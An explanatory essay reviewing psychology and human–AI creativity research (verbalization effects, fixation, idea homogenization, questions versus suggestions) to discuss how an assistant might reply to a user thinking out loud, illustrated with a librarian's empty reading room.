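# How an AI assistant should respond when a user is thinking out loud

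## What thinking out loud is and three ways to answer it

Thinking out loud means putting unfinished thoughts into words to develop them, without a settled request. People do it with colleagues and friends, on paper, and now with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train the models further to reply usefully to whatever a person types. An assistant normally answers every message, but someone who is thinking out loud hasn't said what a good answer would be and may not know.

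Other kinds of messages make it easier to tell what the person wants. Someone who writes "Write a flyer for a coffee morning" wants a flyer. Someone who asks "Would retired people come to a coffee morning?" wants the assistant's own assessment. Someone who says "It's so quiet today, I feel like I've got the building to myself" wants company, so attention matters more than content. All three could say afterwards whether they got what they came for, but a person thinking out loud often couldn't, because they are also working out what they want to know.

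Grammar is a poor guide to whether a user is musing or asking. A sentence with a question mark may not be addressed to anyone, and people switch from musing to asking halfway through a paragraph.

### A librarian and an empty room

Suppose a librarian types this to an assistant: "I'm thinking out loud. The reading room is empty on weekday mornings. Maybe retired people? Or it's something about the noise."

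Few users include a helpful opening sentence like this one. The librarian then gives one observation and two fragments that answer different questions. "Retired people" is probably a guess about who might come, and "the noise" is a guess about why nobody does. The librarian has not yet decided whether to look for new visitors or for a fault in the room, and may not have noticed that these are different problems.

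The assistant can supply ideas by offering new content, such as options, solutions or a rewritten version of the user's idea. For example, it might say, "You could run a coffee hour for retired people, lend the room to a language class, or put felt pads under the chairs."

It can ask a question, or probe, so that the user produces the next content: "What have you noticed about the noise?"

The assistant can also hold back, adding no new content for now. It waits, acknowledges briefly or restates what the user said. For example, it might say, "Empty on weekday mornings. Retired people, maybe, or the noise. Go on."

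None of the three replies is neutral. The list of options treats the retired people as an audience and the noise as a problem to solve with furniture, though the librarian had not settled on either view. The question leaves out the retired people. The restatement adds nothing new, which is a poor result if the librarian was hoping for help. Real replies often combine restating, suggesting and asking, but the three are worth distinguishing because they affect the user's thinking in different ways.

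### What putting thoughts into words does

The case for letting the librarian carry on depends on whether talking helps by itself. Much of the evidence comes from psychologists who were studying something else. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon wanted to use people's spoken thoughts as scientific data, so they had to know whether speaking disturbs thinking.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sorts verbalizing into three levels by how much work lies between having a thought and saying it. At Level 1, a person voices something they already hold in verbal form, such as the digits in a sum. At Level 2, they have to find words for a thought in another form, such as a mental picture. At Level 3, they must also pick out only thoughts of a certain type or come up with reasons before speaking. In this account, only Level 3 changes the course of thinking. Speech at the first two levels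 draws on what is already in short-term memory and slows the person only a little. To explain, a person has to attend to information and relations they would otherwise have passed over, and these then affect where the thinking goes next.

Almost two decades later, Ericsson and Simon defended the distinction in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) against a critic who held that speech itself lifts thinking to a new level. They answered that he had treated two activities as one. In a proper think-aloud session, participants warm up on a problem like 24 × 36, keep their attention on the task, and say fragments such as "carry the 2" and "let's see" without addressing anyone. Studies comparing them with silent participants had found no change in the sequence of their thoughts. People who explain themselves to a listener also have to unpack compressed thoughts, make clear what they are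 referring to, and check that the listener can follow. They drift towards more orderly methods because those are easier to describe, and their performance does change, mostly for the better.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this on a larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining improved performance. Both tended to make people slower.

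The librarian's message falls between these categories. It has the broken syntax of a think-aloud record, but the librarian typed it to an assistant that will reply. If the laboratory results apply here, voicing the fragments should do little by itself. Any benefit would have to come from explaining them, seeing them written down, or reading the reply. Ericsson and Simon report that many scientists call writing the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticize a thought once it is on paper. This is expert testimony rather than experimental evidence, but it is consistent with the other findings.

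The experiments on explaining come mainly from research on learning. Michelene Chi and colleagues use "self-explanation" to mean the inferences learners make while studying that go beyond what the text gives them. In a 1989 study, they watched eight college students work through physics examples. The four who later scored higher on the problems averaged 82% correct and had volunteered about 15 explanations per example, compared with fewer than three for the other four, who averaged 46%. This doesn't show that explaining helps, because stronger students may simply explain more.

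In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted fourteen eighth graders to explain each of 101 sentences about the circulatory system as they read. Ten others read the text twice. One pupil, after reading that the septum divides the heart and that each side pumps blood to a different place, reasoned that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up, which the passage had not stated. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and by 22 in the other.

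The second reading did not equalize study time as intended. The prompted pupils spent two hours and five minutes on average and the others one hour and six, so extra time may account for some of the gain. The experimenter also asked the prompted pupils at 22 points what a part of the system was for, and asked them to clarify vague answers, so the result is partly about being asked questions. Dozens of later studies have also found a benefit from self-explanation prompts, of moderate size on average. In mathematics, however, there is much less evidence that the benefit lasts after a delay or appears in ordinary classrooms.

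Chi and colleagues also cite a review of 19 studies of small-group learning in mathematics and computing. Students who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them had few significant positive correlations with achievement. The evidence is correlational, but it is directly relevant to the librarian, who may give an explanation or receive one depending on how the assistant replies.

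Questions can also steer the user's thinking. Ericsson and Simon warned researchers that asking for one type of information can act as a hint about which aspects of a task matter. They compared asking someone "Did you use X as a subgoal?" with letting the person mention X unprompted, and trusted the second report far more. By the same reasoning, an assistant that asks the librarian "What have you noticed about the noise?" implies that the noise is the promising half of the thought, which it has no grounds for believing.

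### When words get in the way

Some thinking seems to go worse when people put it into words. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler named this effect verbal overshadowing in 1990. Describing something makes people worse at later tasks that depend on it, apparently because their attention shifts to whatever is easy to say. Their participants watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup than those who listed US states and capitals.

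*Registered Replication Report* (2014) found the same effect, but smaller, in two sets of repeat experiments whose plans the researchers had fixed in advance. Participants who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than the comparison group. Those who described him after a 20-minute delay were 16% less likely to do so.

A study of strawberry jam by Timothy Wilson and Schooler is closer to the librarian's hunch about the reading room than research on faces is, because it concerns people's judgments of what is good. Participants who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with expert tasters. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the experts, and their ratings followed the reasons they had written. If this generalizes, asking the librarian to justify a hunch too early could replace it with whatever is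 easiest to defend.

*Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) extended the idea to problem solving. The paper used both problems that can be solved step by step and insight problems, where the obvious approach fails and the answer tends to come suddenly. In one well-known insight problem, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the boy's doctor then exclaims, "This child is my son!" In one experiment, students who thought aloud had a solution rate on insight problems 35 percentage points lower than that of silent students, but did about equally well on the step-by-step problems.

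The researchers gave other students in that experiment a hint that, if stuck, they should consider that they might be in a rut and try another approach. Talkers who got the hint still trailed by 22 points on insight problems. They also trailed by 29 points on the step-by-step problems, which talking had not harmed without the hint. Schooler and colleagues concluded that the type of problem matters less than the type of thinking a person brings to it. The hint led people to search their memories for something they had missed, and talking interferes with that search. The procedure may have added to the harm, because the experimenter prompted anyone who stayed silent for more than 15 seconds, and earlier research had observed that people often go quiet just before an insight.

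These students had followed standard think-aloud instructions, so on Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should not have affected their performance. The conflict is still unresolved. Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, describe several studies that found no harm to insight from thinking aloud, and then report a very large effect. They gave each of 120 students a single problem. In the insight problem, students had to make a deer drawn with five lines face another way by moving one line; 57% of silent students solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked. The non-insight problem was a sum with letters in place of digits, which 30% solved in silence and 80% solved while talking. One problem of each type is little evidence for a general claim. The instructions also told students to explain their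 procedure, which is Level 3 verbalizing. That could account for the gain on the sum, but it doesn't obviously account for the loss on the deer.

Thinking aloud may also affect what people remember when they face a problem. *Skimming the Surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004) reports two experiments, each with 32 students, who read 16 short stories and then judged whether new stories were analogous to any of them. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter, who promises to stop shooting at hawks. In its true analogue, a small country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises peace. Students who thought aloud reported more matches based only on surface details than silent students did. In the first experiment, true analogies made up 20% of the matches reported by students who thought aloud, compared with 53% for silent students. However, the drop in the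 number of true analogies was statistically significant only in the second experiment. A librarian thinking aloud about hours with few visitors might readily think of other libraries but miss the swimming pool across town that has already solved the same problem.

When a problem can be worked through in steps, the studies together support encouraging people to explain. They give some reason for caution when the answer depends on seeing the problem differently, on a distant comparison or on taste. The empty reading room could be either kind of problem. The listener didn't contribute ideas in any of these experiments.

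### Terms from psychology and from AI training

Research on how assistants affect ideas takes much of its vocabulary from the psychology of creativity. Divergent thinking means producing many different possibilities, and convergent thinking means narrowing them to one that works. The librarian's fragments are divergent thinking, and deciding which to pursue is convergent thinking. The standard measure of divergent thinking is the alternative uses test, in which people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object such as a brick. Researchers count the answers and score how varied and unusual they are. The test is quick and its results are easy to compare across studies, but it is at best a rough measure of someone's ability to have a good idea about a library.

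A randomized experiment assigns each person a treatment by chance, for example an assistant that suggests ideas or one that asks questions. Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask an AI for ideas probably differ from people who don't, and simply comparing the two groups would confuse the AI's effect with those differences.

Such experiments often report their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

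d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At d = 0.5, the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group. On the harder questions in the circulatory-system study, the prompted pupils gained 22.6 points and the others gained 12.5, a d of about 1.1. But with only 24 pupils, the data are compatible with a d anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 2.0.

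In AI development, training on human preferences means showing people two or more replies to the same message, recording which one they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce more replies like it. Sometimes another model does the rating instead. The rater judges the reply itself, usually right after reading it. A rater comparing the three replies to the librarian might well favour the list of options because it seems to have taken the most work, and couldn't see what the librarian might have thought of an hour later.

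### What the choice of reply affects

The assistant's choice among these replies can affect four things. The first is idea quality, meaning whether the librarian ends up with a plan that fills the room. An early suggestion can improve the plan, or it can cause fixation, where a person's later ideas stay close to an example they have seen.

Idea diversity is how much the ideas gathered from many people differ from one another, so no single librarian can observe it. If a thousand librarians consult similar assistants and most of them end up planning a coffee hour, each plan may be sound, but the ideas as a group have become less diverse. Researchers call this loss of diversity homogenization.

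Authorship and judgment concern the librarian's relation to the plan. A person has authorship of an idea when they produced, shaped or chose it and can answer for it. Judgment is the user's own assessment of which ideas are good and their decision about what to do with them. Both matter when a colleague at the staff meeting asks, "Why retired people and not students?"

The assistant's response can also affect later ability, which researchers measure as unaided performance, or how well a person does a task once the assistant is gone. Cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, may save the librarian effort this morning but give less practice at working out why a room is empty. A coffee hour suggested by the assistant could fill the reading room by spring and still leave the librarian no better prepared when the children's section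 empties in the autumn.

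## What supplying ideas adds and takes away

If the assistant supplies ideas, within seconds the librarian has a coffee hour, a language class and felt chair pads to react to. The ideas can help someone who is stuck, and they may include knowledge the person lacks. In most experiments, people who get ideas from a language model hand in better work, on average, than people who think alone.

### What a suggestion can add

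Much of the recent research builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, which asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could press a button once to get a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and a third could press it up to five times. Nearly nine in ten people who had the button used it.

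Six hundred readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness than stories by people working alone. The gains from a single idea were smaller. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book.

The weaker writers gained most. Before writing, participants took a quick test of divergent thinking in which they listed ten words as different from one another as they could. For low scorers, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their writing by 10.7% and its usefulness by 11.5%. This brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

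Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung compared ChatGPT with web search and with no help in six experiments on everyday creative tasks. Raters judged the ChatGPT users' answers more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. The effects ranged from d = 0.32 to d = 1.88.

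*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. An assistant could similarly supply missing knowledge to a librarian who knows the building well but has never run an event.

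It is less clear that suggestions make people better at producing ideas themselves. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) studied 75 people who brainstormed either alone or with a model they could ask for ideas. The person and model together produced more ideas than the solo brainstormers, and their ideas were more varied, novel and valuable. This advantage disappeared when only the person's own ideas were counted, and people with the model may even have produced fewer of their own. So the gain came from the model's ideas. That is fine if the librarian only needs a plan, but it is a weaker reason to offer ideas to someone who is trying to work out what they think.

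### Getting stuck on an example

In the classic experiments on fixation reported in *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students a design problem, either alone or with a sketch of one possible solution. One problem was to design a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the cup in the sketch had both. Students who saw the sketch were more likely to include them in their own designs. They produced about as many designs as the other students, but their designs were more like the example, including its faults. Professional engineers showed the same effect.

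*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) draws on two explanations from memory research. The first is that bringing some items to mind makes related ones harder to recall, and the second is that people borrow from examples without noticing. The second suggests that warnings won't help much. In an earlier experiment it cites, participants borrowed from examples even after the experimenters told them not to.

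Their own results suggest the same thing. They asked 83 people to write ten ideas for fitness products and then revise each one to be as different as possible from its first version. This group reached new kinds of ideas no faster than people who had only listed ten ideas.

AI suggestions also draw people toward the ideas they contain. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the first AI idea its writer had received, or with a random AI idea on the same topic if the writer had received none. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% more similar to the AI idea than stories by people working alone.

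Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes a case from Brian Uzzi's classes at Northwestern University. His students spend about four minutes on the ten-word test when they do it themselves, but when they can edit a chatbot's list, most change only a few words and stop after a minute. This is a teacher's observation, not a controlled experiment, but a librarian given a list of three plans would be in much the same position.

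People also fixate on their own first ideas. Someone brainstorming alone often follows a single train of thought, and hearing another person's idea can start a new one. Researchers who study group brainstorming call this cognitive stimulation. If the librarian has spent twenty minutes on retired people, a suggestion about the noise could be a relief. The same suggestion is riskier in reply to the first message, when the librarian hasn't settled on either.

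### Measuring the diversity of a pool

Unlike fixation, which happens to one person, homogenization happens to a pool of ideas from many people. Measuring it requires a way to calculate how far apart ideas are, and most researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates, so each idea becomes a point in space.

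One common measure compares each idea with the average of all the others. For a pool of n ideas, let eᵢ be the embedding of idea i, and let cᵢ be the average of the other n − 1 embeddings. Then:

idea diversity = the average, over all n ideas, of the distance between eᵢ and cᵢ

In a hypothetical example, four librarians each have an empty reading room, and an embedding represents each librarian's idea with two numbers. The first number measures how much the idea changes the room, and the second measures how far it goes to attract new people. One librarian wants to cut the opening hours (0, 0), the second wants carpets and soft chairs (4, 0), the third wants a coffee hour (0, 4), and the fourth wants a recording studio for teenagers (4, 4).

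The average of the last three ideas is (2.67, 2.67), which is 3.77 away from the first. The four points form a square, so each idea is 3.77 away from the average of the other three, and the diversity of the pool is 3.77.

Now all four librarians consult the same assistant. It suggests a coffee hour to everyone, and each moves halfway towards it. The points shift to (0, 2), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 4), and diversity falls to 1.89, half of what it was.

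Suppose instead that the assistant gives each librarian a different one of the four original ideas, and each copies it exactly. Every librarian is then completely fixated, but the pool contains the same four ideas as before, so its diversity is still 3.77. Fixation homogenizes the pool only when people fixate on the same or similar ideas.

Doshi and Hauser used a version of this measure based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they point exactly the same way. A higher average similarity means less diversity.

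Embeddings also reflect wording, which can distort the comparison between people and models. Deng and colleagues give two examples. Two people who both suggested eating more fruit phrased it so differently that their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's "smart kettlebell" and "smart jump rope" scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. When they sorted ideas by content instead, people's ideas were still more diverse than the model's, but by a much smaller margin.

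### What happens across many users

In the story experiment, access to one AI idea made a story more similar to the average of the others by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. Scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about 11% of that range. With access to up to five ideas, it was about 9%, so offering more ideas did little to reduce this effect.

In Lee and Chung's experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were better but less diverse. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed five of the experiments in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). Each participant had submitted one idea, such as a gift or a toy made from everyday objects. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ideas of ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse than those of other participants.

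One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with someone else's, while every idea from the people working without AI was unique. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports the researchers' explanation that the task may have been too constrained for ideas to vary much. The article also notes that participants typed similar prompts, so some of the sameness may come from the users rather than the AI.

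More recent work shows that the timing of AI input makes a big difference. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group wrote alone. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. The third came up with their own metaphors, and the model then offered five ways to explain each one.

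Among native English speakers, the average similarity of a metaphor to the rest of its pool was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 with AI ideas. When the model only helped with explanations, it was 0.426, which was not significantly different from working alone. Non-native speakers showed the same pattern. But when the embeddings included the explanations, the pool from people who had help only with explanations was less diverse than the pool written without AI, because the help had made their phrasing more alike, though not their ideas.

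Other studies compare AI partners with human ones. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner* (2026), Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). The pairs did the alternative uses test and wrote short stories, taking turns to go first. The AI's apparent advantage came mainly from its wordiness. People paired with it gave less creative responses of their own than people paired with a human, and the AI pairs were no more original or diverse than the human pairs. Beaty told McAuliffe, in *Q&A* (2026), that the human pairs produced more diverse ideas and that the benefit of a human partner grew as the work went on. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports a similar result for originality from an experiment with 202 German students.

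These comparisons are a little unfair to the assistant, because the librarian may be alone, with no other partner available.

The same mix of gains and losses appears in work closer to a real job. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to teams making advertisements for a think tank. Teams of a person and an AI produced 50% more ads per worker than teams of two people. Their ads had better text but worse images, and were more like one another.

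The best overall estimate comes from a 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating with AI. They found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity, as Jason Lee reports in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026). A nine-way tie for "Build-a-Breeze Castle" is therefore an extreme case.

In some settings AI does not measurably reduce diversity. It did not among the metaphor writers who got help only with explanations. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Feuerriegel, 2025) found that diversity fell when a model rewrote people's ideas but not when it got them to elaborate. Shiiku (2025) studied networks in which people, AI agents or both repeatedly chose, changed and passed on short stories. The AI-only networks started out with more diverse stories than the human-only ones, and the mixed networks later became more diverse than the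 AI-only ones. Unlike a user in a private chat, each participant worked from whatever story a neighbour had passed on. In experiments with individual users, diversity falls mainly when the assistant supplies the core of the idea.

### Why separate conversations converge

Deng and colleagues trace the lack of diversity in models' ideas to two causes. The first is fixation. A language model writes each word based on everything already in the conversation, so an early idea about a fitness tracker makes later ideas about tracking more likely. The second is that every conversation starts from the same knowledge, whereas each person knows a different small part of what there is to know. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might think of a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, which wouldn't occur to most software engineers.

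A model learns from text by millions of such people, but training blends their knowledge into one pattern. Training on human preferences blends it further by averaging the judgments of many raters. When a thousand people each ask for ideas in a new conversation, they all draw on the same blend.

To separate the two causes, the researchers asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted the ideas into 28 categories covering the type of exercise or health goal, the psychological need and the form of the product. They compared first ideas to see how far apart the starting points were, because nobody had yet had time to fixate. To measure fixation, they counted how many new categories each further idea added, up to a maximum of three, with a lower number meaning more fixation.

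They also ran sessions with personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular character. Some personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs, and others were ordinary people picked at random from a large public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The table shows the results from Deng and colleagues.

| Source of ideas | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per further idea | Distinct combinations of categories in all 990 ideas |
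|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.29 | 1.020 | 208 |
| GPT-4o | 8.71 | 1.023 | 89 |
| GPT-4o with entrepreneur personas | 12.32 | 0.985 | 164 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 14.05 | 0.875 | 208 |

People and the plain model fixated to the same degree, but people were more diverse as a group because they fixated on different ideas. Giving the model ordinary personas made its sessions' starting points about as varied as people's, but also made each session more fixated. This is good evidence that fixation within a session and lack of variety across sessions are separate problems.

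This doesn't seem to be improving in newer models. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.22 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's did. The researchers suspect that training models to be reliable and follow instructions narrows their first ideas to a few likely ones.

On the other hand, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists judged ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Models that reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than models that don't. GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model, so the two results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because each paper gave the model a different starting point, whereas the fitness sessions all began with the same short request.

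In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues coined the phrase "Artificial Hivemind" for the similarity between answers from different companies' models. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and described the answers as forming two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, along with many rarer images such as pickpockets and glaciers. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang's team shared with them, and weaving in only 3.3%.

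Their main criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remains against that fairer standard, since pairs of answers to the same prompt exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do.

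Nobody knows how this compares with people's answers, though people have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

### Making a model's ideas more varied

If starting points and fixation are separate problems, fixing both takes two methods. Deng and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting to reduce fixation. The model first writes ten short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more distinct before developing them into full ideas. This raised the number of new categories per idea from 1.023 to 1.354. In pools of 830 ideas, people produced 196 distinct combinations. GPT-4o produced 85 without chain-of-thought prompting, 152 with it, and 240 when each session also had an ordinary persona.

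Dong and Yakura got a much less encouraging result with personas. They built one for each of their human writers, using details such as age, education and first language, and had three models do the same metaphor-writing task. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one from writers who had seen AI ideas. The best model reached about 75% of the diversity of people working alone.

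The two studies used different tasks and measures. Dong and Yakura relied on embeddings, which tend to exaggerate the gap between people and models. The difference in personas may matter more. A persona such as "award-winning ink chemist" steers a model toward unusual parts of its knowledge, while a list of demographic facts may not steer it toward anything in particular. Either way, the claim that personas can match human diversity is based on fitness products and shouldn't yet be generalized.

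Changing how a model samples each next word has helped less. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common, but in Dong and Yakura's simulations this increased diversity only up to a limit. Only GPT-4o mini, at the highest temperature, went past that limit, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which its inventors had promoted for producing more diverse text. The answers were still similar, so they concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the inventors' data and found no evidence that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

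Rewording the request is easier and works somewhat better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts on 12 topics. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five prompts made the answers more varied. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers that a model could classify, down from 48%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, so some of the added variety may be in how the ideas were expressed.

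*IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar limit. Prompts designed to counter fixation made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a group were still similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. This held across models from different providers, which counts against Meincke's suggestion that teams should consult five models instead of one.

Step-by-step prompting is probably the easiest of these methods to build into an assistant, because the user needn't see the intermediate steps. It would give the librarian three suggestions that differ more from one another. But if every librarian gets the same three, the overall pool of ideas will hardly be more varied. To make the pool more varied, the developer would have to change the starting point from one user to the next. These experiments measured only the models' own output, so we don't yet know whether people who receive more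 varied suggestions produce more varied work.

### Whether one user should care

The librarian could fairly say that none of this is their problem. If the suggestion works, it doesn't matter to them that a thousand other towns hold identical coffee hours, because those don't take anyone away from their reading room.

Doshi and Hauser describe this as a social dilemma: each writer gains by using AI ideas, but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories. Dong and Yakura found the same conflict in metaphor writing. AI ideas improved ratings of how apt and well explained the metaphors were, for both native and non-native speakers. Help with explanations alone protected the diversity of ideas but gave non-native speakers no significant benefit on average.

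The librarian's argument is weaker where people compete. Uzzi tells students that a fast answer is no advantage if someone else can get the same one just as fast. If the librarian applies for a grant and forty other applicants also propose a coffee hour, the librarian could miss out on the money because the proposal doesn't stand out.

Sameness can also be a sign of a weak plan. The birdwatcher's hiking app is unusual because it uses something the birdwatcher knows and most people don't. The librarian may know something similar, such as that the room emptied the month the bus timetable changed. An idea the assistant would give any library can't take this into account, because the librarian hasn't mentioned it yet and may not have realized it matters.

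The benefit of suggestions also depends on the user. In the metaphor experiment, AI ideas raised scores for novelty and surprise more for native speakers' low-scoring metaphors than for their high-scoring ones. Among non-native speakers, only the weakest metaphors improved on this measure. Someone who is already good at coming up with ideas may gain very little from suggestions and lose what is distinctive about their own ideas.

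Even so, much of the objection still holds. A user with no competitors, no special knowledge of the problem and no ideas of their own has good reason to take the coffee hour, and turning it down would not noticeably make everyone's ideas more diverse. But the developer's single decision about the assistant's default reply affects every user who types two fragments about an empty room. The developer could have the assistant give different users different starting points without leaving any of them much worse off, as long as the unusual suggestions are as good as the usual ones, which Deng and colleagues did not test.

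## Asking questions instead of answering

If diversity falls mainly when an assistant supplies the core of an idea, one remedy is for it to ask the user for the idea. The assistant would then ask the librarian "What have you noticed on those mornings?" rather than offer three plans. Litt (2023) proposed this in a conversation with ChatGPT, about three months after it came out. Litt wrote that guiding your own thinking can feel like hard work, and that even fairly standard questions make it easier to keep going.

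Experiments since then mostly favour asking. But in the most successful ones, the assistant also gave people information, so it is hard to tell how much the questions helped on their own.

### Four kinds of question

Questions differ in how much content they add. A clarifying question asks what the user means: "When you mention the noise, what do you have in mind?" The librarian may think the room is too loud, or so silent that visitors feel watched. An assistant that suggests felt chair pads has assumed it is too loud. Answering the question makes the user put a vague thought into words, but it often helps the assistant more than the user, because the assistant needs the answer to reply sensibly.

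An eliciting question, such as "What else have you noticed on weekday mornings?", asks the librarian to say more. It introduces almost no new ideas, so whatever the librarian says next comes from their own thinking. The question stays this open only if it doesn't single out the noise or the retired people.

A testing question asks what would make an idea fail: "Suppose you put on something for retired people and nobody came. What would be the most likely reason?" It helps someone who wants to know if their plan is any good. It's riskier when the user has only part of an idea. The librarian might abandon a promising thought because they can't defend it yet, or switch to one that's easier to defend, as the jam tasters did when they had to give reasons.

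A leading question such as "Have you considered a coffee hour?" presents the assistant's own idea as a question. There is no obvious reason why the librarian would fixate on that idea less than if the assistant had suggested it plainly.

Many questions fall between these types. "Could it be too loud for them?" is both a request for clarification and a theory. A rough check is whether the answer could contain anything the assistant hadn't already put into the question. If the librarian can only answer yes or no, the answer probably can't contain anything new.

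### Questions against suggestions and rewrites

The most thorough comparison comes from Sebastian Maier, Manuel Schneider and Feuerriegel, who registered the plans for two experiments in advance and ran both with GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that is well behind current ones. In the first, 486 people in the UK had to think of a new use for car features such as cameras, sensors, lights and speakers. The researchers randomly assigned them to five conditions:

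- No AI: people worked alone.
- Plain chatbot: people chatted freely with GPT-4.1, which had no special instructions.
- Model-led: people wrote an idea of at most ten words, and the model rewrote it to be more novel, useful and detailed. They could then edit the result.
- Suggestions: people wrote an idea, and the model offered three ways to make it more novel and later three ways to make it more useful. They did the revising themselves.
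- Questions: people wrote an idea, and the model prompted them for alternatives, asked them to choose the most creative one, and then asked questions to help them develop it.

Four people who worked in innovation at a large car manufacturer rated every idea from 1 to 7 for originality and usefulness, and the average of the two was its quality score. For diversity, the researchers applied a version of the measure from the four librarians example within each condition. Felt ownership was the average response, from 1 to 7, to five statements such as "I have made substantial contributions to the content of the resulting idea." Workload combined ratings of mental demand and effort, each from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages from the car experiment.

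| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Felt ownership | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |
| Plain chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |

Questions improved quality compared with working alone (d = 0.36), but the model's rewrites improved it more (d = 0.55). The difference between questions and rewrites is small (d of about 0.2), and the researchers did not test it directly. Suggestions and the plain chatbot produced no significant improvement. No group scored highly, since the raters' instructions defined a 3 as "low". The advantage of questions over no AI is also somewhat uncertain, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09) in a backup analysis that compared ranks and corrected for all ten possible pairs of conditions.

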